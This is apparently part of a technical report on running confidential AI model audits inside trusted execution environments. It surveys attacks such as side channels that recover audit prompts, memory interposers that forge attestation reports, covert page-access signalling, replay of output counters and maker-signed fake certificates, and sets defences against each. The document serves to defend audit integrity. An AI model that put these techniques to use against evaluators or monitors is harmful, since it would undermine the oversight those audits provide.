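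C first has to find the table in physical memory. Hornetz and colleagues did this by sending the model specially written prompts and watching which pages it used. This took about ten seconds per page, or six hours for all 2,175 pages. They then observed the model processing 500 one-sentence questions once each, and used another language model to tidy up the results. The recovered text was on average 91.5% similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2% for Gemma 3. At 91.5%, roughly one character in twelve is wrong, so D could still recognise most of A's questions.

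A confidential GPU doesn't prevent this, because tokenisation normally happens on the CPU. The need for special prompts is a bigger obstacle, since C can't normally send prompts into an audit enclave. But D's software might run warm-up prompts when it loads the model. If D and C are the same company, that company could choose warm-up prompts that help it find the table, so A should read the start-up code.

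Jo, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SparSEEty*, recovered both prompts and responses from a TDX machine by tracking which memory pages the program read. Some programs save time by skipping neurons that the current token doesn't activate, so the pages they read reveal which neurons were active. Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to reconstruct the text almost perfectly, and slowed the model by only 3.7% to 7.2%.

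The attack applies to models that run on a CPU with software that skips neurons, and the attacker needs a copy of the base model's weights. An outside cloud company usually wouldn't have the weights of a closed model, but D does, and could attack the audit if it also ran the machine. A can prevent this by requiring software that doesn't skip neurons.

#### Timing and length

*Spill The Beans* (2025) summarises research on leaks that need no access to the machine's memory. A model's response time shows roughly how many tokens it produced, which can reveal, for example, the target language of a translation. Many services also send each token as soon as it is ready, so the sizes of the encrypted messages show the length of each token. Researchers have reconstructed whole sentences from these lengths.

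An audit enclave can hold all replies until the end, which hides individual tokens from anyone watching the network. But C may still see how long the machine works on each question. Refusals are usually short, so C could make a fair guess at which questions the model refused.

#### Weights

The evidence that side channels can expose the weights of a large language model is much weaker. Yuan and colleagues trained a neural network to turn ciphertext patterns into weights for a substitute model, which performs the same task as the original but has different weights. In their main tests, the substitutes reached 77% to 97% accuracy on tasks such as recognising digits and classifying photographs.

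These were small models, and for most of them Yuan and colleagues simulated the observations because their tool didn't work with AMD's current firmware. The method also splits a task with ten possible answers into ten yes-or-no tasks, each with its own substitute model. A language model chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary (128,256 for Llama 3.2), so the method looks impractical for language models. A model on a confidential GPU does most of its arithmetic in the GPU's own memory, where C can't read the ciphertext.

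*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) shows that watching which memory pages an SGX enclave accesses can reveal the weights of a neural network running inside it. The paper does not test the attack on a large model either.

The danger is greater if only part of the model runs in the enclave. Some designs do this to save protected memory, and disguise the data they send to an ordinary GPU. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) found that such systems reuse the secret values used for the disguise. The attack recovered the secrets of one layer of a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights in about six minutes, and it also scaled to a model with 405 billion. The flaw is in the software's design, so no chip update will fix it. D should keep the whole model inside the protected area.

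#### Deliberate signals

The leaks described so far are accidental, but D's code could also leak data deliberately. If D and C are the same company, the code could access one page of memory to signal a 0 and another to signal a 1, while C records the order. A thousand questions of 400 characters contain 3.2 million bits, so about 3.2 million page accesses would transmit the whole test. A cap on the enclave's output wouldn't apply to these accesses. A sandbox that only blocks files and network connections wouldn't stop them either, because every program has to use memory.

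### What D and A can do about it

Patches are the first defence, and A can enforce them by setting minimum versions in its verifier. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the microcode that fixes StackWarp, another attack that corrupts a running enclave, for each affected chip. It also shows that fixes can arrive slowly, since AMD released the microcode on its own in July 2025 but the firmware package for one family of chips only in December.

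The operator may also know about a flaw before the auditor does. Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy to AMD on 6 January 2026, and AMD published its notice four months later. Such a delay gives the manufacturer time to prepare a fix, but in the meantime an auditor who relies on public notices won't know to reject affected machines.

Intel and AMD mainly recommend constant-time code for the leaks that remain. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) states that software inside the enclave can prevent this type of attack by following Intel's guidance. This seems realistic for the tokeniser. Hornetz and colleagues built one whose memory accesses don't depend on the text, and they found the slowdown acceptable because the model itself takes much longer. *OTRO* (2026) explores a similar solution that hides which table entry a program is reading.

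An audit may allow an even simpler solution, in which A tokenises its questions on its own computer and sends the enclave only the token numbers. D would have to share its tokeniser, but for many models it is already public. Other software in the enclave could still create leaks, for example a grading program that searches the replies for certain words. A can use a toolkit like SNPeek to look for such leaks during a rehearsal with dummy questions.

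To use ciphertext hiding, A only needs to choose a recent AMD chip and check that the feature is on. It stops C's software from reading the ciphertext, but not someone with a device on the memory bus.

A dedicated machine keeps out other customers who might share the processor, but it does little against C, whose hypervisor still manages the memory. Moving the audit to a cloud company unconnected with D helps more, because most of the prompt leaks benefit D only if C passes on what it sees.

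Padding hides the length and timing of replies. If the replies average 200 tokens and the longest has 1,000, the enclave can generate 1,000 tokens for every question and discard the extras. The test then generates five times as many tokens, which is practical for a few hundred questions. Processing many questions together takes less compute than padding and makes the timing of each one harder to measure, but it hides less.

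Software inside the enclave can also check for surveillance. Hornetz and colleagues note that their attack causes unusually many page faults and cache misses, which a monitor inside the virtual machine could count. Running time alone is a poor indicator, because SparSEEty causes only a small slowdown. A monitor might detect an attack only after C has read some of the questions.

### Can the design be made tight?

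Gloria Z argues that a large number of vulnerabilities doesn't necessarily mean the approach is broken. Complex systems always have bugs, and closed designs slow down the people looking for them. Much of the record fits this view. In February, AMD (2026) published fixes for a batch of flaws found by its own staff and outside auditors, as expected for a regularly inspected product. Ciphertext hiding stopped software attackers from exploiting a whole class of leaks.

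The record on TDX is less encouraging. Intel added a defence against *single-stepping*, in which C interrupts an enclave after almost every instruction to observe it in detail. *TDXploit* (2025) showed how to predict the defence's behaviour and use it to single-step with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was better than without the defence. Page observation is even harder to eliminate, because C has to manage the memory of the machine it rents out.

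Both views are probably right about different attacks. Chip makers can fix a faulty instruction or a badly protected table, unless the fault is in read-only memory, as on Milan. But some leakage will remain as long as the enclave shares a processor with software that C controls. The programs inside the enclave therefore have to be written so that this leakage reveals little.

This is tolerable for D if the whole model runs on a recent confidential GPU, since none of the attacks described here recovered a large language model's weights in that setup. A has more reason to worry, because two attacks in 2026 recovered prompts from TDX machines. Patching can protect A's next test, but D will still know any questions it has already seen.

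## Physical attacks on memory and forged attestations

An operator who can open the machine has more options than one who controls only its software. The cheapest tool is a memory interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and can record or alter data passing between the processor and the memory. In October 2025, researchers announced that they had used one to steal a key that Intel's attestations rely on, which let them forge a report for an enclave that didn't exist.

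### Why server enclaves are easier to attack

Intel's first enclaves, on ordinary PCs, resisted interposers better than its current servers do. They used a counter $n$ that changed each time the processor wrote to a block of protected memory, and the encryption depended on the counter as well as on the value $v$ and the address $a$:

$$c = E(v, a, n)$$

Writing the same value twice to the same address therefore gave two different ciphertexts. The processor also checked the counter when it read the block back, so nobody could replace the block with an old copy without being detected.

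The processor couldn't hold all the counters, so Intel stored them in ordinary memory and protected them with a tree of further counters, keeping only the top of the tree on the chip. Each extra level of the tree protects eight times as much memory, but also uses memory and slows the processor down (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, 2025, first published by Intel in 2021). According to *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, Intel wanted to go from 512 megabytes of protected memory to a terabyte. That is about 2,000 times as much and would have taken four more levels.

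Intel dropped the tree instead. Its servers now compute $c = E(v, a)$, as AMD's do, so the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Johnson and colleagues report that the new design protects against software attackers as well as the old one did, but they acknowledge that it no longer protects integrity or prevents replay against hardware attackers. It keeps data confidential from hardware attackers only if they see the ciphertext once and not while it is changing. That protects against a thief who pulls a memory module out of a server, but not against an interposer, which reads the ciphertext continuously.

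Replay could, for example, defeat a limit on how much data an audit releases. Suppose the program in the enclave counts the bytes it has released to A and stops at 1 MB. If A's staff had access to the memory modules, they could save the encrypted count at the start and keep restoring it, so the program would never reach the limit.

### How TEE.fail works

Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on equipment to observe a server's memory traffic, which they built from second-hand parts using tweezers and simple soldering irons. They cite an earlier estimate that such equipment would cost about $170,000. The attacker also has to control the operating system, which C normally does.

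Their target was the PCK, the processor-specific key that vouches for Intel's attestation keys. To create a signature with it, an Intel enclave processes a secret number a few bits at a time, and each group of bits selects one entry from a table of precomputed values. Suppose the groups have two bits, so the table has four entries:

| Bits | Ciphertext of the entry |
|---|---|
| 00 | 5C |
| 01 | A1 |
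| 10 | 3E |
| 11 | F7 |

If C has matched each ciphertext to its entry and then observes A1, F7 and 5C in that order, C learns that the secret number begins 01 11 00 without breaking the encryption. Chuang and colleagues worked out the PCK after observing only one signature, on a machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date.

With the PCK, C can certify its own signing key and write any TDX report it likes, on any computer. The researchers' forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still got Intel's highest trust rating, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 survey by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. To attack an audit, C would fill in the measurement that D and A expect, A's random number, and a public key whose private half C holds. The report would then pass every check in A's verifier unless Intel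 had learned of the theft and revoked the certificate.

The GPU's attestation doesn't help, because the forger isn't running a protected virtual machine that would check which GPU is attached. Chuang and colleagues presented a genuine NVIDIA report from another computer and ran two applications, including a front end for a language model, without any protection. Both applications used dstack, a toolkit from the company Phala for running ordinary software in TDX machines. An audit enclave built on dstack would have been open to the same attack.

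A forged report is worse for D than an interposer on the audit machine itself. Reading 70 gigabytes of weights through repeated ciphertexts would be very hard, since weights seldom repeat in a useful way. With a forged report, C receives the decryption key from D's broker. C could also publish a signed score for an audit that never took place.

The attack was somewhat less damaging on AMD's chips. On Zen 5 processors, Chuang and colleagues used their interposer to get around ciphertext hiding and recover signing keys from a confidential virtual machine. The cryptographic software they attacked was written to run in constant time, so this usual defense against side channels doesn't stop an interposer. However, those keys were in the virtual machine's memory. AMD's attestation key is in a separate security processor, and TEE.fail did not extract it. An attacker therefore has to tamper with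 the AMD machine that receives the secrets, whereas someone who steals a key from one Intel machine can use it to impersonate an enclave anywhere.

### Three related attacks

| Attack | Disclosed | Target | Cost of equipment | Access needed | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Late 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | $10 | The memory modules | Firmware checks the memory at start-up |
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | A memory slot, for under 45 minutes | None planned |
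| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | About $50 | A memory slot | None for the affected machines |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, all with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | A memory slot, plus control of the operating system | None planned |

WireTap uses the same principle as TEE.fail on an older type of memory. It used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret, a blockchain that runs private programs in SGX, and obtained the network's secret seed.

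BadRAM and Battering RAM use *aliasing*, which makes two addresses refer to the same memory location. The processor guards the enclave's address, but C's software accesses the same memory through the other one. Asad and colleagues describe the start-up check in AMD's firmware as a direct response to BadRAM. Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM evades such checks. KU Leuven, whose researchers developed Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, adds that the attack leaves no trace.

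### Whose job is physical security?

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that TEE.fail works and says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains the company's earlier exclusion of such attacks and lists fourth-generation Xeon through Xeon 6 processors as affected.

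The researchers reply that many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. One of their examples is BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. They showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security expert Schneier (2025) agrees that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

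The chip makers are right that they never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel published the limits of its server encryption four years before TEE.fail. But this exclusion means that customers have to trust C not to tamper with the hardware, even though they don't trust it with software access to their data. This can still be reasonable, because outside hackers rarely get physical access to the memory slots, and a rogue administrator can copy data from a desk far more discreetly than a technician can attach a circuit board to a running server.

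Most companies that relied on attestation alone no longer do. The Ritual survey found that every blockchain network that publicly responded to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had another control on who could join or added one afterwards.

### What this means for the 2026 pilot

Google supplied both the model and the TDX machine for the double-blind pilot. The evaluators' prompts were therefore safe from Google only if nobody there attached an interposer to that machine or forged an attestation report with a key taken from another machine. The evaluators had no way to check whether anyone had done either.

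It is very unlikely that anyone physically attacked the servers. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres, and points out that an attack would involve a chain of people, any of whom might report it. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that a cloud company caught tampering with its own servers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. Google would be risking its huge cloud business to obtain a few sets of test prompts.

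The argument is weaker for a developer that runs the audit in its own data centre and sells no cloud services. It has fewer outside customers to lose, and passing a safety test might decide whether it can release a model. The argument is also weaker against a government that can order a cloud company to cooperate and keep quiet about it.

### Who should host the machine

Whoever hosts the machine could attack its memory, so D has to trust A's staff with the weights if A hosts it, and A has to trust D's staff with its questions if D does. A large cloud company with no stake in either side is usually the best host, because it would gain little from stealing the weights or the questions and has a lot to lose. D and A should check how independent the company is, since cloud companies often invest in AI developers or build their own models.

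Besides choosing a neutral host, D and A need evidence that the attestation report comes from a machine in that host's data centre. An attacker using TEE.fail can forge reports from anywhere, so without this evidence D and A could choose a well-guarded data centre and still send their keys to the attacker's laptop.

#### Lists of approved processors

Intel's certificate for each PCK contains an identification number for the processor, so someone who steals the key from one machine can forge only reports that appear to come from that machine. If C gives D and A the audit machine's number in advance and both brokers reject every other number, a key stolen from another machine is useless. A list of accepted numbers would be tedious to maintain for a cloud service with thousands of changing machines, but an audit may need only one entry.

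D and A still have to know that the number belongs to C's machine. There are now several ways to establish this:

| Method | Who vouches for the machine | Hardware | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's host registry | Google, through a public lookup | Intel TDX | In use |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The owner signs a statement about the machine | Intel SGX and TDX | Software published, format still a draft |
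| AMD's VLEK | AMD gives a registered cloud company its own signing key | AMD SEV-SNP | For cloud companies |
| TEE Anchor | The owner signs a certificate for the processor | Intel, AMD and Arm | Prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The owner certifies a separate security chip, which the software ties to the report | Intel TDX | Prototype |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Witnesses from several organisations | Demonstrated on Intel TDX | Early use |

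Google's registry is the easiest to use. According to Flashbots, a company that builds Ethereum infrastructure, a verifier extracts the number from the report's certificate and looks it up with a single web request. Intel's method works for any owner of Intel machines. In *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a July draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), the owner signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it, and the verifier doesn't have to rely on anything the machine reports about its owner.

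*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) applies the same idea to chips from several makers. The check added about five milliseconds to verifying an Intel report. The Arm version has run only in emulation because no production hardware was available.

These methods mostly show who owns a machine, and D and A infer its location from that. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach (2026) warn in *Mind the Gap* that someone at the data centre could remove an approved machine from the building, and that it would keep passing the check until its endorsement expired or the owner updated its records. Endorsements that expire sooner reduce this risk, and an audit could use one that lasts a day.

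None of this protects A from the hardware's owner. In the Google pilot, checking Google's registry could have ruled out a forger using a machine at home, but it would only have confirmed that the hardware belonged to the company whose model was being tested.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance has outsiders inspect the hardware to avoid relying on the owner's word. In its first ceremony, members attested five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb (zkVerify, 2025). *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that this human-witness level is the only one of three planned levels in operation, and that checking every processor by hand doesn't scale. The scaling problem matters much less for an audit on one machine.

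#### Seals and inspections

D and A could also watch the machine themselves. An interposer has to go into a memory slot, so somebody has to open the case. Before an important audit, the two sides could take these steps together:

1. They open the machine and check that nothing sits between the memory modules and their slots.
2. They reset the processor's SGX identity. This gives the machine a new identification number in Intel's ownership scheme, so a key that somebody stole from it earlier no longer matches.
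3. They record the new number and have their brokers accept only that one.
4. Each side puts its own numbered seal on the case, and a camera records the machine until the audit ends.
5. They check the seals before publishing the result.

Nobody seems to have tried sealing the server case for an AI audit. A seal shows that somebody opened the case, but only afterwards, when the model weights or audit questions may already have been stolen. Hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices that banks use to store keys, are built to detect intrusion, but an eight-GPU server is much larger and technicians have to be able to repair it.

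Apple goes further in its own AI data centres by combining certified hardware with intrusion detection, according to *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025). But the paper also notes that outsiders can't verify Apple's process independently, so it would not settle a dispute between a developer and its auditor.

#### Stronger memory encryption

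The best remedy would be a server chip that changes the ciphertext on every write and protects against replay, as the first enclaves did. Chuang and colleagues say Intel can't add this to existing processors with an update. Sakurai wrote in September 2026 that waiting for a robust hardware fix was unrealistic, noting that Intel has discontinued the PC version of SGX partly for performance reasons.

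The improvements that have shipped give only partial protection. On fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors, C can switch on a mode that adds a cryptographic integrity check to memory. Intel (2025) says this gives additional protection against aliasing attacks such as Battering RAM. Intel doesn't claim the same for attacks that only observe, such as TEE.fail, and its list of processors affected by TEE.fail includes both generations. A should still ask for the mode, because it makes active tampering harder. If C offers a newer chip, A's engineers should ask the maker whether writing the same value twice to the same address produces different ciphertexts.

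Software can provide part of the missing protection. According to a passage quoted in the comments below Schneier's post, one short-term option is to put a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of data before the processor encrypts them, so that the ciphertext no longer repeats. This doubles the memory the data takes up, which would be impractical for a terabyte of weights but trivial for encryption keys and a file of test questions. D and A can do this only in software they control, so it would not protect the PCK, which Intel's code handles.

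## Trusting the chip maker and its keys

Even if the chip makers fixed every known flaw and nobody ever opened the server's case, D and A would still depend on the company that made the chip. That company designs the circuits, installs the secret behind the attestation key, signs the firmware and issues the certificates used to verify attestation reports. Trask and colleagues call some of this trust unavoidable, because the microcode and the security processor's firmware are closed and nobody outside the company can rebuild them.

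### How a maker could certify a false machine

A dishonest maker M could help C forge a report much as TEE.fail forged its reports, but without attacking a chip first. M would generate a key pair on an ordinary computer and issue a certificate stating that the private key belongs to a genuine, fully updated chip. A's verifier would then accept a forged report signed with that key, and A's broker would send the question key to M's computer.

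M may be able to forge reports without issuing a new certificate. Sakurai writes that the maker knows each chip's attestation key or the secret it is derived from, so M could sign a forged report with a real chip's key. A thief with M's certification key could also forge reports, as could a government that ordered M to cooperate.

All of them need a way to put the false machine between A and the real enclave, which normally takes C's help, so Trask and colleagues say that the maker and the cloud company would have to collude. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) adds that such an adversary could pass off a fake TEE as real but couldn't necessarily decrypt one already running. The danger is therefore greatest just before D and A release their keys.

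M's power to sign firmware is a separate problem. Trask and colleagues argue that an operator can't use the closed firmware to target one victim, because it is identical for every customer. That argument holds only if M doesn't help the operator. AMD's reports identify firmware by version number, so a dishonest maker could in principle build a second version with a back door, sign it under the same number, and give it only to C.

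### Mistakes, theft and government orders

Honest mistakes are the best documented of these worries. In February 2025, AMD disclosed that an administrator could load malicious microcode and break the confidentiality and integrity of SEV-SNP machines. Google's researchers had told AMD about the flaw, later named EntrySign, in September 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025).

A processor accepts new microcode only if AMD has signed it, and the signature covers a short fingerprint of the file. A post on Openwall (2025), a security mailing list, traces the flaw to AMD's choice of fingerprint, a function called AES-CMAC. It works through a file in blocks $m_1, m_2, \ldots$ and, apart from an adjustment to the last block, computes

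$$c_i = E_k(c_{i-1} \oplus m_i),$$

where $E_k$ is encryption with a key $k$. Matching a given fingerprint is hard only for people who don't know $k$. According to TechSpot, AMD had used an example key from NIST's public documentation since its first Zen processors. Anyone who knows $k$ can write whatever malicious blocks they like and then add one more,

$$m_i = c_{i-1} \oplus E_k^{-1}(c^*),$$

which brings the calculation to any value $c^*$ they choose. They can therefore give a forged file the fingerprint of a genuine one.

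Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) lists every generation from Zen 1 to Zen 5 as affected and says that a complete fix requires a BIOS upgrade from the computer's manufacturer. AMD also updated the SEV firmware, but Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-56161* explains that this update supports attestation on repaired systems and doesn't repair the signature check. A mistake like this exposes a maker's whole product line at once. But the maker wants to fix it, and A can refuse machines without the fix.

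The evidence on theft is more mixed. Researchers have already extracted keys from individual chips, but the maker can revoke an affected chip's certificate. A stolen certification key would be much worse, because the thief could certify any number of fake chips, and revoking the key would also invalidate the genuine chips it had certified. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, notes that much of the design data for leading AI chips has reportedly been stolen, though the companies presumably guard their signing keys more closely.

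An attacker could also exploit the production process. Flashbots describes steps in which as many as ten parties may get access to a chip. It also describes a database of public keys, collected during manufacture, that the attestation service later relies on. Someone who could add a false entry to such a database might not need to steal a key.

The argument that a chip maker could deliberately cooperate with a government is strong, but the evidence is indirect. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* points out that nothing in the attestation protocol stops a maker and a spy agency from issuing valid attestations together. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention speculation that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Outsiders could study those standards, but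 one extra certificate shown only to A would be much harder to notice, so the lack of public cases should give D and A little reassurance.

### Commercial audits and rival states

In a commercial audit, the parties can usually accept this risk. They already use chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA for their own work, and a maker caught forging a certificate would lose far more than a set of test questions is worth. In the Google DeepMind pilot, even a foreign government body, Singapore's AI Safety Institute, put its prompts on Intel and NVIDIA hardware.

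Suppose the United States and China agree to test whether each other's models can help with biological weapons. Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable to rely only on chip makers based in one country. That concern applies to Chinese makers as well as American ones. Baker and colleagues list Huawei among the designers that have built or announced confidential computing, and an American auditor would be very unlikely to accept Huawei's signature alone.

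If D keeps the machine in its own country, D can see it and connect to it directly, so nobody can easily trick D into sending its weights to a fake machine. D's main worry is a back door in the real chip. A connects from abroad, so it also has to worry about forged reports, especially if D's government has influence over the maker.

D may also hold the hardware for years, which gives its engineers time to practise attacks on identical chips. The chip's cryptography may become obsolete in that time, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that cryptography built into hardware can't be updated. Somebody would then have to replace the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That cost would matter for a treaty covering a country's whole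 stock of AI chips, but much less for an audit on one machine.

Some doubt that rival states can trust any complex chip. Baker and colleagues call the security problems of on-chip verification severe and unsolved. They point to a mixed track record, designers who put speed ahead of security, and suppliers that one side doesn't trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that both sides would need to trust every company in the supply chain, including NVIDIA, TSMC, Micron and Intel, and that building this trust might take years of collaboration.

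*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a design intended to avoid this problem by not requiring any processor that both sides trust. Passive optical splitters copy the traffic on a data centre's cables, so each side can check the other's devices with its own. The two sides jointly generate any random numbers the system needs, and neither can control the outcome. The design is still conceptual. Unlike a confidential audit, it only records what enters and leaves a data centre, and a separate secure facility would have to check the underlying data.

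Optimists think chips could eventually replace a neutral inspector. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes mechanisms on AI chips that would act as a trusted third party between states. Aarne and Petrie, in a companion report, think that a basic version of the necessary oversight could grow fairly quickly and that very high assurance is likely achievable with enough time. Gloria Z expects commercial demand for private AI to pay for part of the work, but still calls the makers' control of chip keys the biggest open question.

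The sceptics have the stronger argument about today's chips. But an audit needs far fewer machines than a treaty that monitors every data centre, and Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters that both sides physically secure. If guards from both sides watch the machine from delivery and control every cable, a forged report is of little use and a back door offers few ways to get data out. The guards would then provide much of the assurance that the maker's certificate provides in a commercial audit.

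### Using two makers' hardware

Repeating the audit on machines from different makers, as Schnabl and colleagues suggest, protects the result at the expense of secrecy. To see by how much, suppose each machine has a 0.1 chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The figure is only an illustration. With two makers, a false result requires both machines to be compromised:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

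A leak requires only one:

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$$

| Number of makers | Chance that a false result passes | Chance that a secret leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.271 |

Repeating the audit on a second machine with another maker's chip makes a false result ten times less likely but a leak almost twice as likely. A can reduce its own risk by using only retired questions on the second machine, but D's weights still have to go into both.

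Assuming independence is optimistic, because Intel and AMD are both American and one government might be able to compel both. If there is a 0.05 chance of that, and each machine's total risk is still 0.1, the chance that both are compromised is about 0.053 instead of 0.01. That removes much of the benefit of using two machines, while the chance of a leak falls only from 0.19 to about 0.147. If both machines use NVIDIA GPUs, they also share a chip maker.

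Aarne and Petrie describe an arrangement that avoids part of this trade-off. Two rival blocs each build a small security processor to the same specification, everything passes through both, and the device locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor can't easily send out a secret, because the other would produce a different output. Both sides still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, and the arrangement doesn't stop leaks through side channels. It is meant for a small processor that guards an AI chip, and duplicating the AI chip itself would cost far more.

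### Open designs

The most advanced remedy is to publish the design of the root of trust. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenTitan, an open security chip, ships in Chromebooks, and that Caliptra, an open block for secure boot and attestation, ships inside data-centre chips. Thijsman and colleagues cite policy work, including recommendations from national cybersecurity agencies, that treats open firmware and standard attestation protocols as prerequisites for independent verification.

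Openness also lets researchers search the designs for bugs. MacDonald and colleagues gave AI agents the source code and threat models of Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related project, OpenPRoT. The maintainers confirmed 64 of the agents' findings as previously unknown security-relevant bugs. Some of these are missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access. In a separate test on 34 known bugs in Caliptra's core firmware, the agents found 17 with their best model, so a clean scan would be weak evidence that the code has no bugs. Finding bugs before production is especially important for the boot ROM and the circuits, which nobody can patch afterwards.

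An open root of trust is only a small part of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that open processors are far slower than leading AI chips, so for now the model has to run on a closed design. Baker and colleagues warn that the open root of trust could be a decoy that isn't properly connected to the rest of the chip. A also can't tell from the design whether somebody kept a copy of a particular chip's secret.

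### Inspecting manufacture

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) explains that most chip designers send their layouts to an outside foundry. A saboteur there could add a hidden circuit that stays inactive until a particular signal triggers it. To check for this, inspectors can remove a chip's layers one by one, scan each with an electron microscope, and compare the result with the published layout. This destroys the chip, so they can examine only a sample of chips.

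Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in a thousand. If a batch contains $n$ bad chips and inspectors sample a fraction $p$, the chance of picking at least one bad chip is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

With $p = 0.001$ and 1,000 bad chips, this is about 63%. With one bad chip it is 0.1%, and an attacker may need only one to cheat in an audit. A could make cheating harder by choosing the audit machine at random from C's servers shortly before the test, so that an attacker would have to compromise many of them.

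The techniques exist, but routine inspection doesn't seem close. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) says that companies have no practical way to screen incoming chips quickly enough at scale, and proposes checking their power use for anomalies. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no single technique gives enough protection and recommends combining several. Official guidance is also at an early stage. Rambus, a chip technology company, reports that in August 2026 the NSA published a catalogue of threats to custom chips and the first of three planned reports on levels of assurance.

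### Keys from physical variation

Inspecting a chip can't show who knows its secret key, but a *physically unclonable function* might help protect that key. This is a circuit that measures tiny manufacturing differences between its own components, which vary from chip to chip, and turns them into a key. The key should be the same each time on that chip and different on any other. The maker doesn't have to choose the key or write it into the chip, so it has no list of keys that somebody could steal.

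Gloria Z sees this as the main possible exception to the rule that D and A must trust the maker about keys. The exception is only partial, because someone must still vouch that a public key came from such a circuit in a genuine chip. If only the maker does this, it can still falsely vouch for a key from an ordinary computer. The idea is also at an early stage for GPUs. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) cites a two-page proposal from 2020 to derive such a function from a GPU's error patterns, which is far from a product an auditor could rent.

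### Shared certification

The last remedy is to require someone else's signature as well as the maker's. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements, which have shipped, and Sakurai's prototype, TEE Anchor, add the machine owner's signature. The owner can also withdraw a TEE Anchor certificate without waiting for the maker. Both schemes still rely on the maker's root certificate. The owner signs only the chip's identification number, which a dishonest maker could copy into a false certificate.

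D and A could also sign the chip's public attestation key, which they would record together when the machine is installed. Their brokers would accept no other key, so the maker could no longer invent a new one for the same chip. The maker could still cheat if it had kept the chip's original secret. Sakurai's certificates already have room for the public key, but the verifier doesn't check it because the key changes with each security update. For an audit that lasts a day, D and A can postpone updates until the test is over.

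## Linking the attested result to the model people use

Suppose the chip maker is honest, nobody has tampered with the machine, and the audit ends with a signed score of 95%. A regulator who checks the signature can conclude that a specific program ran specific weights on specific questions, all identified by their hashes, and that the result was 95%. The regulator still doesn't know whether D sells those weights, whether the questions tested anything useful, or what D runs on its other machines.

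Imamura (2026) points out in *Attestable Audit* that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable certificates. A can count the runs through its key broker, but a regulator who sees only the published results can't. Imamura therefore recommends that whoever relies on the results prescribe the audit configuration instead of accepting whatever the developer presents. Logging the start of every audit would also help, because it would reveal missing results.

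### Serving the audited model from an enclave

The most direct way to show that customers get the audited model is to run it for them in an enclave too. This is the third stage of the protocol by Schnabl and colleagues:

1. A fresh enclave starts, downloads the audit's signed statements from the transparency log, and includes them in its own attestation.
2. D loads the weights. The enclave hashes them and stops if the hash differs from the audited one.
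3. The customer checks the attestation and sends an encrypted prompt $p$.
4. The enclave returns the reply $x$ with a signed statement, $A_{M,\,p \to x,\,R}$, that ties together the model, the prompt, the reply and the audit result $R$.

If the reply explains how to break into a company's network, the customer can give the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audited model wrote the reply. The auditor could then add similar questions to its next test.

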